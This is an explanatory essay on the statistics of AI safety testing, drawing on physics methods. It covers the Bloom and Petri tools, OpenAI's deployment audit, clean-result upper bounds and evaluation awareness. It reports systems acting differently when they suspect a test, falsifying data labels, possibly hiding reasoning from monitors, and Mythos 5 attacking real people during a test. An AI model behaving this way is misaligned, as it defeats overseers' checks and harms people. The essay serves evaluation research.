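Some researchers treat the two kinds of search as stages of one process. They use an open-ended search to generate hypotheses, then check them with a targeted test on fresh data. ATLAS planned its general search this way. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar order for AI testing, using Petri first to find examples of a behaviour and then Bloom, a companion tool from Anthropic, to measure how widespread it is.

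### Why the second test needs fresh data

Suppose an AI auditor runs 50 sessions in each of 200 settings, such as tax advice or medical records, and the system under test lies in 2% of sessions whatever the setting. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of five or more lies in any one setting is about 0.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 200 settings reaches five is 47%. If that setting is tax advice, the auditor sees lies in 10% of those sessions and may wrongly conclude that the system is especially dishonest about tax.

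They can't check this against the same 50 sessions. They picked tax advice because its count was high, and even if no setting were special, they would find a count that high somewhere nearly half the time. Fifty new sessions about tax would be a fair test. If the true rate is 2%, the new sessions should produce one lie on average, and the chance of five or more is again 0.3%.

Testers should also fix the definition of the behaviour before they run the new sessions, as in deployment simulation. Petri, unlike Bloom, lets its auditor rewind. This adds another bias because the number of bad transcripts depends partly on how persistent the auditor was.

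Physicists get fresh data by recording more collisions, while AI testers can either rerun the same scenario or write new ones. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently drew out the behaviour, some consistently did not, and others gave mixed results. A rerun therefore shows whether an oddity was a fluke in one scenario, but testers need new scenarios to learn whether it happens elsewhere.

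### How Bloom measures a behaviour

A researcher starts Bloom with a "seed", a file that describes the behaviour and sets options such as the length of the conversations. The seed can include example transcripts, perhaps from a Petri audit. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. An AI agent reads the description and any examples, and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
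2. The agent invents detailed scenarios that might draw the behaviour out.
3. An auditor like Petri's runs the scenarios.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the system showed the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, usually the share of sessions that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for four behaviours in 16 AI systems, running three sets of 100 sessions for each pairing of behaviour and system. One behaviour was "delusional sycophancy", in which a system encourages a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathy with a pet. They seeded that test with two examples from real use. Devising, refining and running all four tests took only a few days.

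Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviours, so the researchers tested Bloom on behaviours they had planted. They gave systems secret instructions to act in ten odd ways, and Bloom distinguished the altered system from the ordinary one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary system did about as often. Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, also ranked 40 transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86, though the researchers had refined its instructions partly by studying its mistakes.

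The elicitation rates depend heavily on how Bloom is set up. One system was altered to become peppier as a conversation went on. With most auditors, it scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary system, but with GPT-5 as the auditor the difference was only 1 point. A team using GPT-5 might have dismissed a real behaviour as a false lead. The scenarios are also meant to provoke the behaviour, so a rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of real conversations will show it. Deployment simulation is better suited to estimating how often it will occur in real use.

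Passing transcripts from Petri to Bloom can also make the second test less independent than it looks. In a study of whether systems favour their own work, adding one example to the seed raised the measured rates of favouritism, probably because the new scenarios then resembled one that had already produced the behaviour. Testers may be able to leave the examples out, since Bloom detected the planted quirks about as well without them.

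Once testers have measured a behaviour, they can add it to the standing tests for later systems. Anthropic has made this easier by building Bloom into Petri. Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs, so a system cannot simply memorise the answers. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude system since Sonnet 4.5.

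A standing test can still lose its value if developers keep retraining a system until it passes. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) warns that each fix may be reasonable, but that repeatedly spotting bad behaviour and training it away "is itself an optimization process" and may produce systems that merely look good on whatever the developer checks. This is a reason to keep exploring even when there are already many standing tests.

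### From exploratory work to standards

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend, made an early argument for making exploratory work more rigorous. Its *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) says that most scientific and engineering fields begin with exploratory research and turn it into standards rigorous enough for industry norms and laws. It gives the example of aviation, where early pioneers concentrated on getting planes to fly reliably, and detailed safety rules backed by statistics came decades later.

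Apollo thought tests for dangerous capabilities were still early in their development. It cited research in which small changes to prompt format moved some systems' scores by as much as 76 percentage points. In a mature field, it said, testers would know how much of a system's possible input their tests covered, and could say, for example, that a bad outcome had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance under normal use. It suggested learning from physicists' 5-sigma rule. Apollo was writing about how testing methods mature, though, and did not propose putting every odd finding through two stages.

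In its later work, Apollo Research calls for more than counting bad behaviour. It says in *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) that tests can find examples of scheming in existing systems but cannot yet show which causes of scheming will get worse as training grows. Apollo hopes to find "scaling laws" that would predict this. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, which is closer to targeted testing.

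Others doubt that the field has matured much. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, says that the science of evaluation is "non-existent", mostly because some people ignore the lessons of the past.

### Named and unnamed risks in the EU code

The European Union included both kinds of search in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced systems a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every developer who signs must assess:

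- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over an AI system
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers must also look for risks that the code does not name. They draw on past incidents, near misses and monitoring of released systems to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They then decide which of these are "systemic", based partly on whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely.

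If a risk qualifies, developers must write scenarios for it, run tests and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, just as they do for the four named risks. But the rules for deciding what is acceptable are looser. For a named risk, developers must define measurable levels based on capabilities, including at least one that the system has not reached. For other risks, they can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

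The code requires open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this testing is part of analysing each risk the developer has already identified, so exploration comes second. For instance, a developer might have to explore a system's hacking abilities in an open-ended way, but only after listing cyberattacks as a risk. Developers must take account of what they learn about their systems, so a surprise can still add a risk to the list, but the code does not specify how strong the evidence has to be.

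### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose testers can run 10,000 automated sessions and reserve half for named threats. They must divide the other 5,000 between exploration and follow-up tests. The numbers in this example are invented.

Exploration turns up one oddity per 100 sessions, and nearly all of them are harmless. A follow-up test takes 200 new sessions. The system also has one dangerous behaviour, which the audit notices once per 2,000 exploratory sessions on average. With E exploratory sessions, the chance of noticing it at least once is

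1 − e^(−E/2000)

The testers cannot tell which oddity is dangerous, so they choose at random which ones to follow up.

| Exploratory sessions | Oddities found | Follow-up tests affordable | Chance of noticing the danger | Chance of noticing and testing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 5 | 86% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 10 | 78% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 15 | 63% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 39% | 39% |

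The team that explores most is the most likely to notice the danger but the least likely to test it. With only 1,000 exploratory sessions, half of the follow-up budget goes unused because there is nothing left to test. The best split is about 1,700 exploratory sessions, which leaves just enough budget to follow up everything the testers find.

The answer changes if testers can always rank the dangerous behaviour among their top five oddities. In that case, the best of the four choices is 4,000 exploratory sessions, which give an 86% chance of noticing and testing the behaviour. So the right split depends on how well testers can recognise a serious lead, which nobody has measured. Giving half the sessions to named threats is also an assumption, and justifying it would require an estimate of how much danger comes from threats nobody has named.

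### When an oddity deserves a test

ATLAS based its threshold for a follow-up on a background predicted by the Standard Model. AI testers have no equivalent model, so they cannot do the same. Comparisons with earlier systems can mislead, because an unaltered system may already have the behaviour, as Bloom's result on self-promotion shows.

The threshold for running a follow-up test should probably depend on the possible harm and the cost of the test. One transcript of apparent sabotage might justify 200 automated sessions, while an odd turn of phrase might have to appear many times first. A trial with human volunteers costs far more, so testers would want stronger evidence. They also need to decide what result would confirm the behaviour. If they expect a harmless quirk to occur in 0.5% of the new sessions and a serious behaviour in 5%, they could require at least five cases in 200. The serious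 behaviour would meet that requirement about 97% of the time and the harmless quirk less than 1%.

### Who can stop a release

Under the EU code, developers may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. A pending test of a serious risk would therefore be a good reason to wait. But the developer also decides whether an odd finding points to a systemic risk. To reduce this conflict of interest, the code suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development.

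If regulators could halt development, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, they might treat any unexplained oddity as a sign that the developer's list of threats is incomplete. If they applied this rule literally, they might stop every release, since testers will always have some oddities they cannot explain.

A more modest proposal is to let outsiders work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments be continuous and have clear procedures for escalating concerns. Apollo warns that they may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,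 had pledged.

Developers also have options between a full release and none. The EU code mentions giving a system to vetted users first and widening access as monitoring results come in. A developer could also release a chatbot without the tools that would make a suspected behaviour dangerous.

### Finding time for a second stage

The practical objection is that testers barely have time for one stage. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. The system falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier OpenAI system, but 41–51% of samples included a statement that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate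 for most tests.

Automation solves part of the problem. Anthropic says Petri lets researchers test a hypothesis with "only minutes of hands-on effort", and Bloom can produce a follow-up test within days. But neither tool can speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers, and faster testing does not stop a system from recognising that it is being tested.

Testers can also start earlier. Apollo points out that tests of the finished system delay its release, while earlier assessments can run in parallel with training. Testers could explore an unfinished version for weeks, write their follow-up tests and save the final days for running them on the finished system. Those final runs would still be necessary, because later training might have removed the behaviour they had found or merely hidden it. If new behaviour appeared only in the finished system, a developer with a fixed release date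 would have to delay the release, limit it or accept the risk.

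## What a clean result allows one to conclude

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for three days and found a low rate of misbehaviour that it could not interpret. Testers often look for a danger, find little or nothing, and then have to tell a developer or a government what that clean result rules out. For a targeted test, they can work out part of the answer with simple arithmetic.

### A hundred failures in a row

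Suppose testers give an AI system 100 attempts at breaking into a mock network, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. As with an empty count in a particle search, the testers can exclude any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If all 100 test attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate per attempt is about 3%. This gives little assurance if an attacker can also try 100 times, because a 3% chance each time amounts to about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. To limit that overall chance to 5%, testers would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, which takes around 5,800 failures in a row.

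The limit also applies only to what the testers managed to get out of the system. Suppose they achieve a fraction e of the success rate that a skilled user would achieve. The limit on the skilled user's success rate is then

0.03 / e

If the testers draw out only half of what the skilled user could, the limit rises from 3% to 6%. This fraction, e, corresponds to the efficiency in a particle search.

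The fraction of a skilled user's success rate that testers achieve, e, can be very small. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same system better scaffolding, the software that supplies its tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first testers' rate was about a fourteenth of the later single-attempt rate. If e is that small, 100 failures would rule out only success rates above about 42% for a skilled user. If the system cannot do the task at all without a tool that the testers left out, e is zero and the failures set no limit on a skilled user's success rate.

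Even perfect elicitation would give a limit only for the mock network. Barnett and Thiergart explain that if a system correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard test, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set. Real attacks do not come from that set. A real network might have a careless employee or an unpatched computer that the mock one lacks, or it might have better defences, and nobody knows how to convert a limit for one into a limit for the other. Physicists also have to apply results from simulated collisions to real ones, but they can correct their simulations using control regions in the data. Testers have no comparable supply of real attacks on power stations.

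### Whether tests can give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities but not upper bounds. A success proves that the system can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers used poor methods. They do not think that more thorough testing of the current kind would solve this, because there is no principled way to tell when testers have elicited the best performance a system can give.

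They also point out that AI systems can learn from material in their prompts. A system that can do most steps of an attack might learn the missing ones from a manual that the attacker pastes in. Even a system that narrowly fails at every step might succeed with this help, so clean results on the separate steps do not show that it would fail at the whole attack.

Refusals can also make a result look cleaner than it is. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that some systems Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. They want companies to report results both with and without safeguards. A clean result without safeguards is evidence that the system lacks a capability, while a clean result with them may show only that the system refuses, and someone may later find a new way around the refusals.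 Even when both results are clean, Bowen and colleagues say, the tests give only a lower bound on the risk.

An official making a decision about a system usually needs to know what likely attackers could do with it, rather than an absolute upper bound on what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle find this out if they had better access than the attackers, including the chance to train the system further on the dangerous task. If developers also publish how much effort the testers made and which tools they used, outsiders can judge whether an attacker would be likely to do better. The resulting limit is conditional, as is ATLAS's limit on the top squark, which assumes a particular kind of decay.

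This reply holds only if the system stays secure. If a developer releases the system's weights (the numbers that training produces) or someone steals them, attackers can do everything the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current tests overlook important threats or fail to bring out dangerous capabilities.

A safety margin can cover some of the remaining doubt. If testers think better scaffolding could multiply the success rate by 14, they can show that a skilled user's rate is at most 3% by collecting about 1,400 failures instead of 100. But they have to guess the factor, and no number of failures helps if the capability appears only with a tool that nobody has built yet. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use both good elicitation and a safety margin, but it can't specify how large the margin should be.

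The reply is much weaker when the worry is that the system will cause harm on its own, because it is then not enough to be better than human attackers. Developers could train a system on successful examples of a task to try to stop it from deliberately doing badly on the test, but Barnett and Thiergart note that developers can't do this for an attack that no human has discovered.

A clean result on a capability test can support a claim about particular attackers with known resources, as long as the weights stay secure and nobody invents a much better method, but it does not establish that the system lacks the capability.

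Developers also have fewer clean capability results to argue from than they once did. Lawrence Chan of METR said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that companies had implicitly treated low test scores as evidence of safety. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted around the start of 2025 that such arguments would fail within a year. He was roughly right about the most advanced systems, including Astra and Mythos 5.1. Their developers now have to argue that their safeguards will hold and that the system will not misuse its abilities, so more of the clean results that matter concern how a system tends to behave.

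### Searching harder for the same behaviour

A test of a tendency can also come out clean because the testers did not search hard enough. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) showed this by improving Bloom, Anthropic's tool for measuring a chosen behaviour. Ordinary Bloom does not adapt its conversations to the system's earlier replies. WILT runs each scenario several times, and the auditor changes its strategy based on which attempts scored highest.

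WILT also steers the system's own replies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. WILT calculates this probability twice. The first, p, comes from the system as it is. The second, q, comes from the same system with instructions to show the behaviour and with the opening words of a suitable reply already written. WILT then picks the next token with a probability proportional to

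p × q^β

where β sets the strength of the steering. If β is zero, this is ordinary sampling. WILT also excludes any token that the unsteered system would be very unlikely to choose. The aim is to find replies that the system could plausibly have written without help but that might take a long time to turn up.

Skapars and Manino tried this on four small open-weight systems and eight behaviours. With the same amount of computing, WILT drew out more of the behaviour than ordinary Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations. The largest increase in their main experiment was for encouraging self-harm, where Qwen3.5-4B's average score rose from 51% to 100% of the maximum. These percentages are the judge's ratings of how strongly the behaviour appeared, not how often.

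The stronger search also changed which systems looked safe. Under ordinary Bloom, Qwen scored more than 30 points better than Llama-3.2-3B on tests for encouraging self-harm, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Under WILT, the two were equally bad. A company that chose Qwen based on the ordinary results would have thought it was getting a safer system.

Ordinary sampling could have found the same behaviour, given enough replies. In six combinations, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies they needed before the best ones scored as highly as a single steered reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. It was highest for self-harm encouragement in Qwen, where a tester who stopped after 100 ordinary replies would have underestimated how bad the replies could get.

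One objection is that the testers partly create the behaviour by steering the system. Skapars and Manino checked this by calculating how probable each reply was for the unsteered system. They kept the steered replies at least as probable, token by token, as the ordinary ones. But the steered replies were not the ones that ordinary sampling eventually found, and WILT does not measure how often a behaviour occurs in normal use. Two behaviours with similar scores could take very different numbers of ordinary samples to find. The systems were also tiny by current standards, with around 4 billion parameters, and the method needs token probabilities, which companies often withhold from outsiders.

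For developers, who do have the probabilities, the experiment supports both sides of the argument about upper bounds. Better elicitation again turned a fairly good result into a bad one. But on self-harm encouragement, no method raised the average score of Gemma-4-E4B, another of the four systems, above 50%. That is more reassuring than the same score from a weaker search, although WILT still found several conversations that received the maximum score.

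### What OpenAI could exclude without naming a behaviour

In an open-ended search, testers cannot set a limit on one behaviour's success rate because nobody has chosen the behaviour. Williams and colleagues instead stated a limit that applied to any new kind of misaligned behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, they preregistered (published before seeing the data) the hypothesis that no such kind would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

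The exact threshold follows from four numbers:

- the sample has about 700,000 items (N)
- the audit will notice any new kind of behaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample (m)
- there are at most 10 new kinds of behaviour to find (M)
- the chance of missing any kind that is at or above the threshold should be at most 5% (α)

The first step is to divide the 5% among the ten possible kinds, giving each 0.5%. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the total stays within 5% even if the behaviours are related.

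Now take one kind of behaviour that occurs at a rate θ. The number of times it appears in the sample follows a binomial distribution with a mean of Nθ. The audit may miss it if it appears nine times or fewer. The threshold is the rate at which this has a probability of exactly 0.5%:

Σ (from k = 0 to 9) C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)^(N − k) = 0.005

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N. Because N is large and θ is tiny, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and is easier to check. With μ = Nθ, the condition becomes

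e^(−μ) × Σ (from k = 0 to 9) μᵏ / k! = 0.005

A mean of 20 satisfies it. If a behaviour should appear 20 times on average, it will appear nine times or fewer in only 0.5% of samples. The threshold is therefore

θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0000286, or 0.00286%

which is one in 35,000. When OpenAI audited the sample, it found no new kind of misbehaviour, so on these assumptions it could exclude anything more common than that.

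The same calculation shows which assumptions matter most:

| Occurrences needed | Kinds assumed | Mean count required | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.0022% |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 0.0029% |
| 10 | 100 | 23.7 | 0.0034% |
| 50 | 10 | 70.1 | 0.010% |

Raising the number of possible kinds from 10 to 100 barely changes the threshold. How the auditors define a kind matters more, because if they split one broad behaviour into several narrow ones, each may appear fewer than ten times even though the behaviour as a whole is common.

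The assumption about the audit has a much larger effect. Williams and colleagues assumed perfect recall, meaning that the audit never misses a new kind of behaviour that appears ten times. If the audit needed 50 occurrences to detect the behaviour, the threshold would rise to about 0.01%. If it could not detect the behaviour at all, there would be no threshold. ATLAS had the same problem with its "model-independent" limits, which apply only to the part of a signal that the search can detect.

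Williams and colleagues checked the audit in hindsight and found only one success, "calculator hacking", in which ChatGPT used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. This behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.4, occurring 35 times per 100,000 replies, about 12 times the threshold, so detecting it does not show that the audit can spot something much rarer.

Other testers have been more cautious about recall. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, to estimate how many the monitor would miss, and reported its counts as lower bounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its systems had broken into real computers, and found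 three. The scan had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI's claim also covers only ordinary traffic. The sample came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its systems. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, coding agents, and software that connects directly to OpenAI's systems. A behaviour confined to those uses could be common without appearing in the sample. The conversations came from only two weeks, 12 to 26 March 2026, and Williams and colleagues found that rates of known misbehaviour often varied more while a system was in use than from one system to the next.

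OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4, so although it could conclude from the clean result that nothing new and common had gone wrong, the result came too late to inform the decision to release. OpenAI could make the same calculation for simulated conversations before a release, but it would have to assume that the simulation produces each behaviour as often as real use does. That assumption was wrong for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, which is below the threshold, and the real rate was 35.

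How reassuring a threshold of one case in 35,000 replies is depends on the harm. A harmless quirk that rare hardly matters. But GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, only slightly above the threshold. An equally serious new behaviour that was slightly less common could have gone unnoticed. In a hypothetical service that produced 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur more than 2,800 times a day.

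A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably escape both this search and a simulated release. OpenAI would need a sample of 200 million conversations to apply the same rule to it, or about 53 million if the auditors could recognise the catastrophe from a single case. For very rare and severe harms, testers therefore have to create the dangerous situation on purpose, and the system may then detect the test.

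### When the system recognises the test

If top squarks exist, they decay in the same way whether or not the ATLAS detector is recording. Physicists can therefore use simulated particles to estimate what fraction of real ones their search would detect. An AI system can respond to signs that someone is testing it, so it may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this problem with psychology studies in which people who know about the test conditions change their behaviour.

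Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the system to tell tests from real conversations. They also checked the system's written reasoning for mentions that it might be in an alignment test, which is a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the system.

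| Type of conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The near-perfect scores for conventional tests show that GPT-5.2 could recognize them as tests, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it took them. The copy knew that some of the transcripts were tests, and it relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The other two measures are closer to what testers want to know, but they can miss awareness that the system does not write down.

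OpenAI found in March 2026 that this kind of reasoning can arise without anyone intending it. During part of the training that made its o3 system more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one scenario that tempts the system to falsify a log, o3's misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between that stage and release, while metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. This clean result could mean that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched. OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which was true.

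Newer systems show more of this awareness in some of the most important tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so most often in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy or discovering unethical conduct. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the second figure, that many of the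 properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a system behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one 96% of the time. Of 100 clean tests, only about four would then be evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. Four clean results give a 95% upper limit of 53% on its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is unobserved, compared with 3% for a hundred. If the system suspected every test, the results would set no limit on that rate.

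Real systems are probably not that consistent, because considering that a situation may be a test is different from acting on it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has not estimated how much this awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit, and a judge found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the system's choices. The figures for three earlier systems were between 32% and 36%. But cheema says Anthropic's system card gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

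A system's belief that it is in a test can make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the system thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour should count for less when the system suspects a test, since it may stop behaving well once it no longer suspects one.

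One remedy is to make tests more like real use. Deployment simulation does this well, as the 5.12% in the table shows, but ordinary conversations rarely give a system a chance to do something catastrophic. Systems tend to recognise the tests that do give them that chance as tests. In a test that invites the system to sabotage safety research, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 44% of cases.

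Researchers can also try to measure whether a system recognises a test without saying so. A small experiment at UK AISI, described in *measuring non verbalised eval awareness*, used systems trained to believe they should add a certain kind of note to their code during tests. Extra notes then showed that a system thought it was being tested, even if its reasoning did not mention this. Because the system must be trained to do this beforehand, the method can help researchers check other ways of detecting awareness but cannot be used directly on an ordinary system.

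Testers therefore have to qualify even a clean result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four systems in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. They also measured whether the systems could tell the tests from real use. In a later round of sabotage tests, UK AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that evaluation awareness needed more work.

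Developers can combine a clean result with other evidence. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its systems are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across many situations. Only one of its four reasons is that its alignment tests found none. The others are its experience with earlier systems, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, and the particular training that the systems received. Together, these reasons make a stronger argument than the tests alone, but they are not fully independent, because much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier systems also comes from tests. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

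## How many false alarms a wide search raises

A wide search can also turn up results that look alarming but mean nothing. Physicists can calculate how often chance alone will produce such results if they know how many places they have searched. People who test AI systems usually don't know that number, and they also have to allow for mistakes by the AI judges that read their transcripts.

### One striking result among 686

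The local p-value of an excess is the probability that background alone would produce one at least as large at that particular place. The global p-value is the probability that background alone would produce one anywhere in the search. If a search covers N independent places and the smallest local p-value is p, each place has a chance of 1 − p of showing nothing so striking, so

global p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N

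ATLAS's general search covered 686 classes of events. If there were nothing to find and each class gave one independent p-value, the chance that at least one would fall below 0.001 would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁸⁶, or about 50%. For a threshold of 0.0001, the chance would be 6.6%.

In ATLAS's simulations, that second figure was about 15%. It is higher mainly because the algorithm had already picked the most striking region within each class, so each class had many chances to produce a small p-value.

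The formula also assumes that the classes are independent, but they share uncertainties. For example, if the simulation of jets is slightly wrong, every class with jets may be off in the same direction. If all 686 classes were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.001 would be 0.1%, the same as for a single class. Positive correlation therefore lowers the chance of at least one false alarm.

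Correlations between event classes make false alarms come in groups. According to *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena*, 2% of the background-only simulations had three or more classes with p-values below 0.0001. If the classes had been independent, with the same 15% chance of at least one such p-value per simulation, only about 0.06% of simulations would have had three or more. Several simultaneous excesses are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if the classes were independent.

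### Correcting for the number of places searched

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest local p-value by the number of places searched. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 686 classes below 5%, physicists would require a local p-value below 0.05/686, or about 1 in 14,000. This limit holds however the places are correlated, but the correction is stricter than necessary when many of them test nearly the same thing.

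Physicists can avoid this by repeating the entire search on simulated background, as ATLAS did. This automatically accounts for the correlations and the scanning within each class. Grosso and colleagues regard it as the gold standard when it is feasible. But establishing a global significance of 5 sigma takes around 10 million simulations, and any errors in the simulated background carry over into the result.

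Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells found a shortcut for searches that scan a range of masses for a bump. At each mass, physicists calculate a number q, which for an excess is roughly the square of its local significance in sigmas. Plotted against mass, q makes a wiggly curve. Each time the curve rises through a given level, background has had roughly one separate chance to imitate a particle at that level. Physicists count these upcrossings at a low level, c₀, where they are common enough that about a hundred simulations will do. The number at a higher level, c, falls off in a known way, so

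global p-value ≈ local p-value + N₀ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

where N₀ is the average number of upcrossings at the low level. In an example from Grosso and colleagues, N₀ is 4.6 at a level of 0.5. Suppose the largest bump has a q of 10, which is about 3.2 sigma and has a local p-value of 0.0008. The second term is 4.6 × e^(−4.75), or 0.040, so the global p-value is about 4%. A bump that size is some 50 times likelier to appear somewhere in the range than at one mass chosen beforehand. Physicists call this ratio the trial factor. It is larger when they look for narrower bumps, because more of them fit into the range.

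The remaining option is to split the data, as in the two-stage searches described earlier, so that no correction is needed. But the significance of a real signal grows only with the square root of the amount of data, so a signal that would reach 5 sigma in the full data set would reach about 3.5 sigma in half of it.

### What counts as "elsewhere"

All these corrections depend on what physicists count as the search. A graduate student who finds a bump at one mass may count only the other masses on the same plot. The person in charge of the experiment's supersymmetry searches could reasonably count every plot in those searches, and the laboratory's director could count every analysis at every experiment. Grosso and colleagues point out that a 3-sigma excess can be noteworthy to the student but unremarkable to the other two. By convention, physicists correct only for the search they are publishing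 and rely on the 5-sigma rule to cover the rest.

The rule began as a rough correction for the whole field. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that particle physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce several 4-sigma effects and more than a hundred 3-sigma effects among them, enough to explain many of the supposed particles that nobody could confirm. A 5-sigma fluctuation would occur only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld added that, with "a little enthusiasm", physicists could easily inflate a 2- or 3-sigma bump by making choices after they had seen it.

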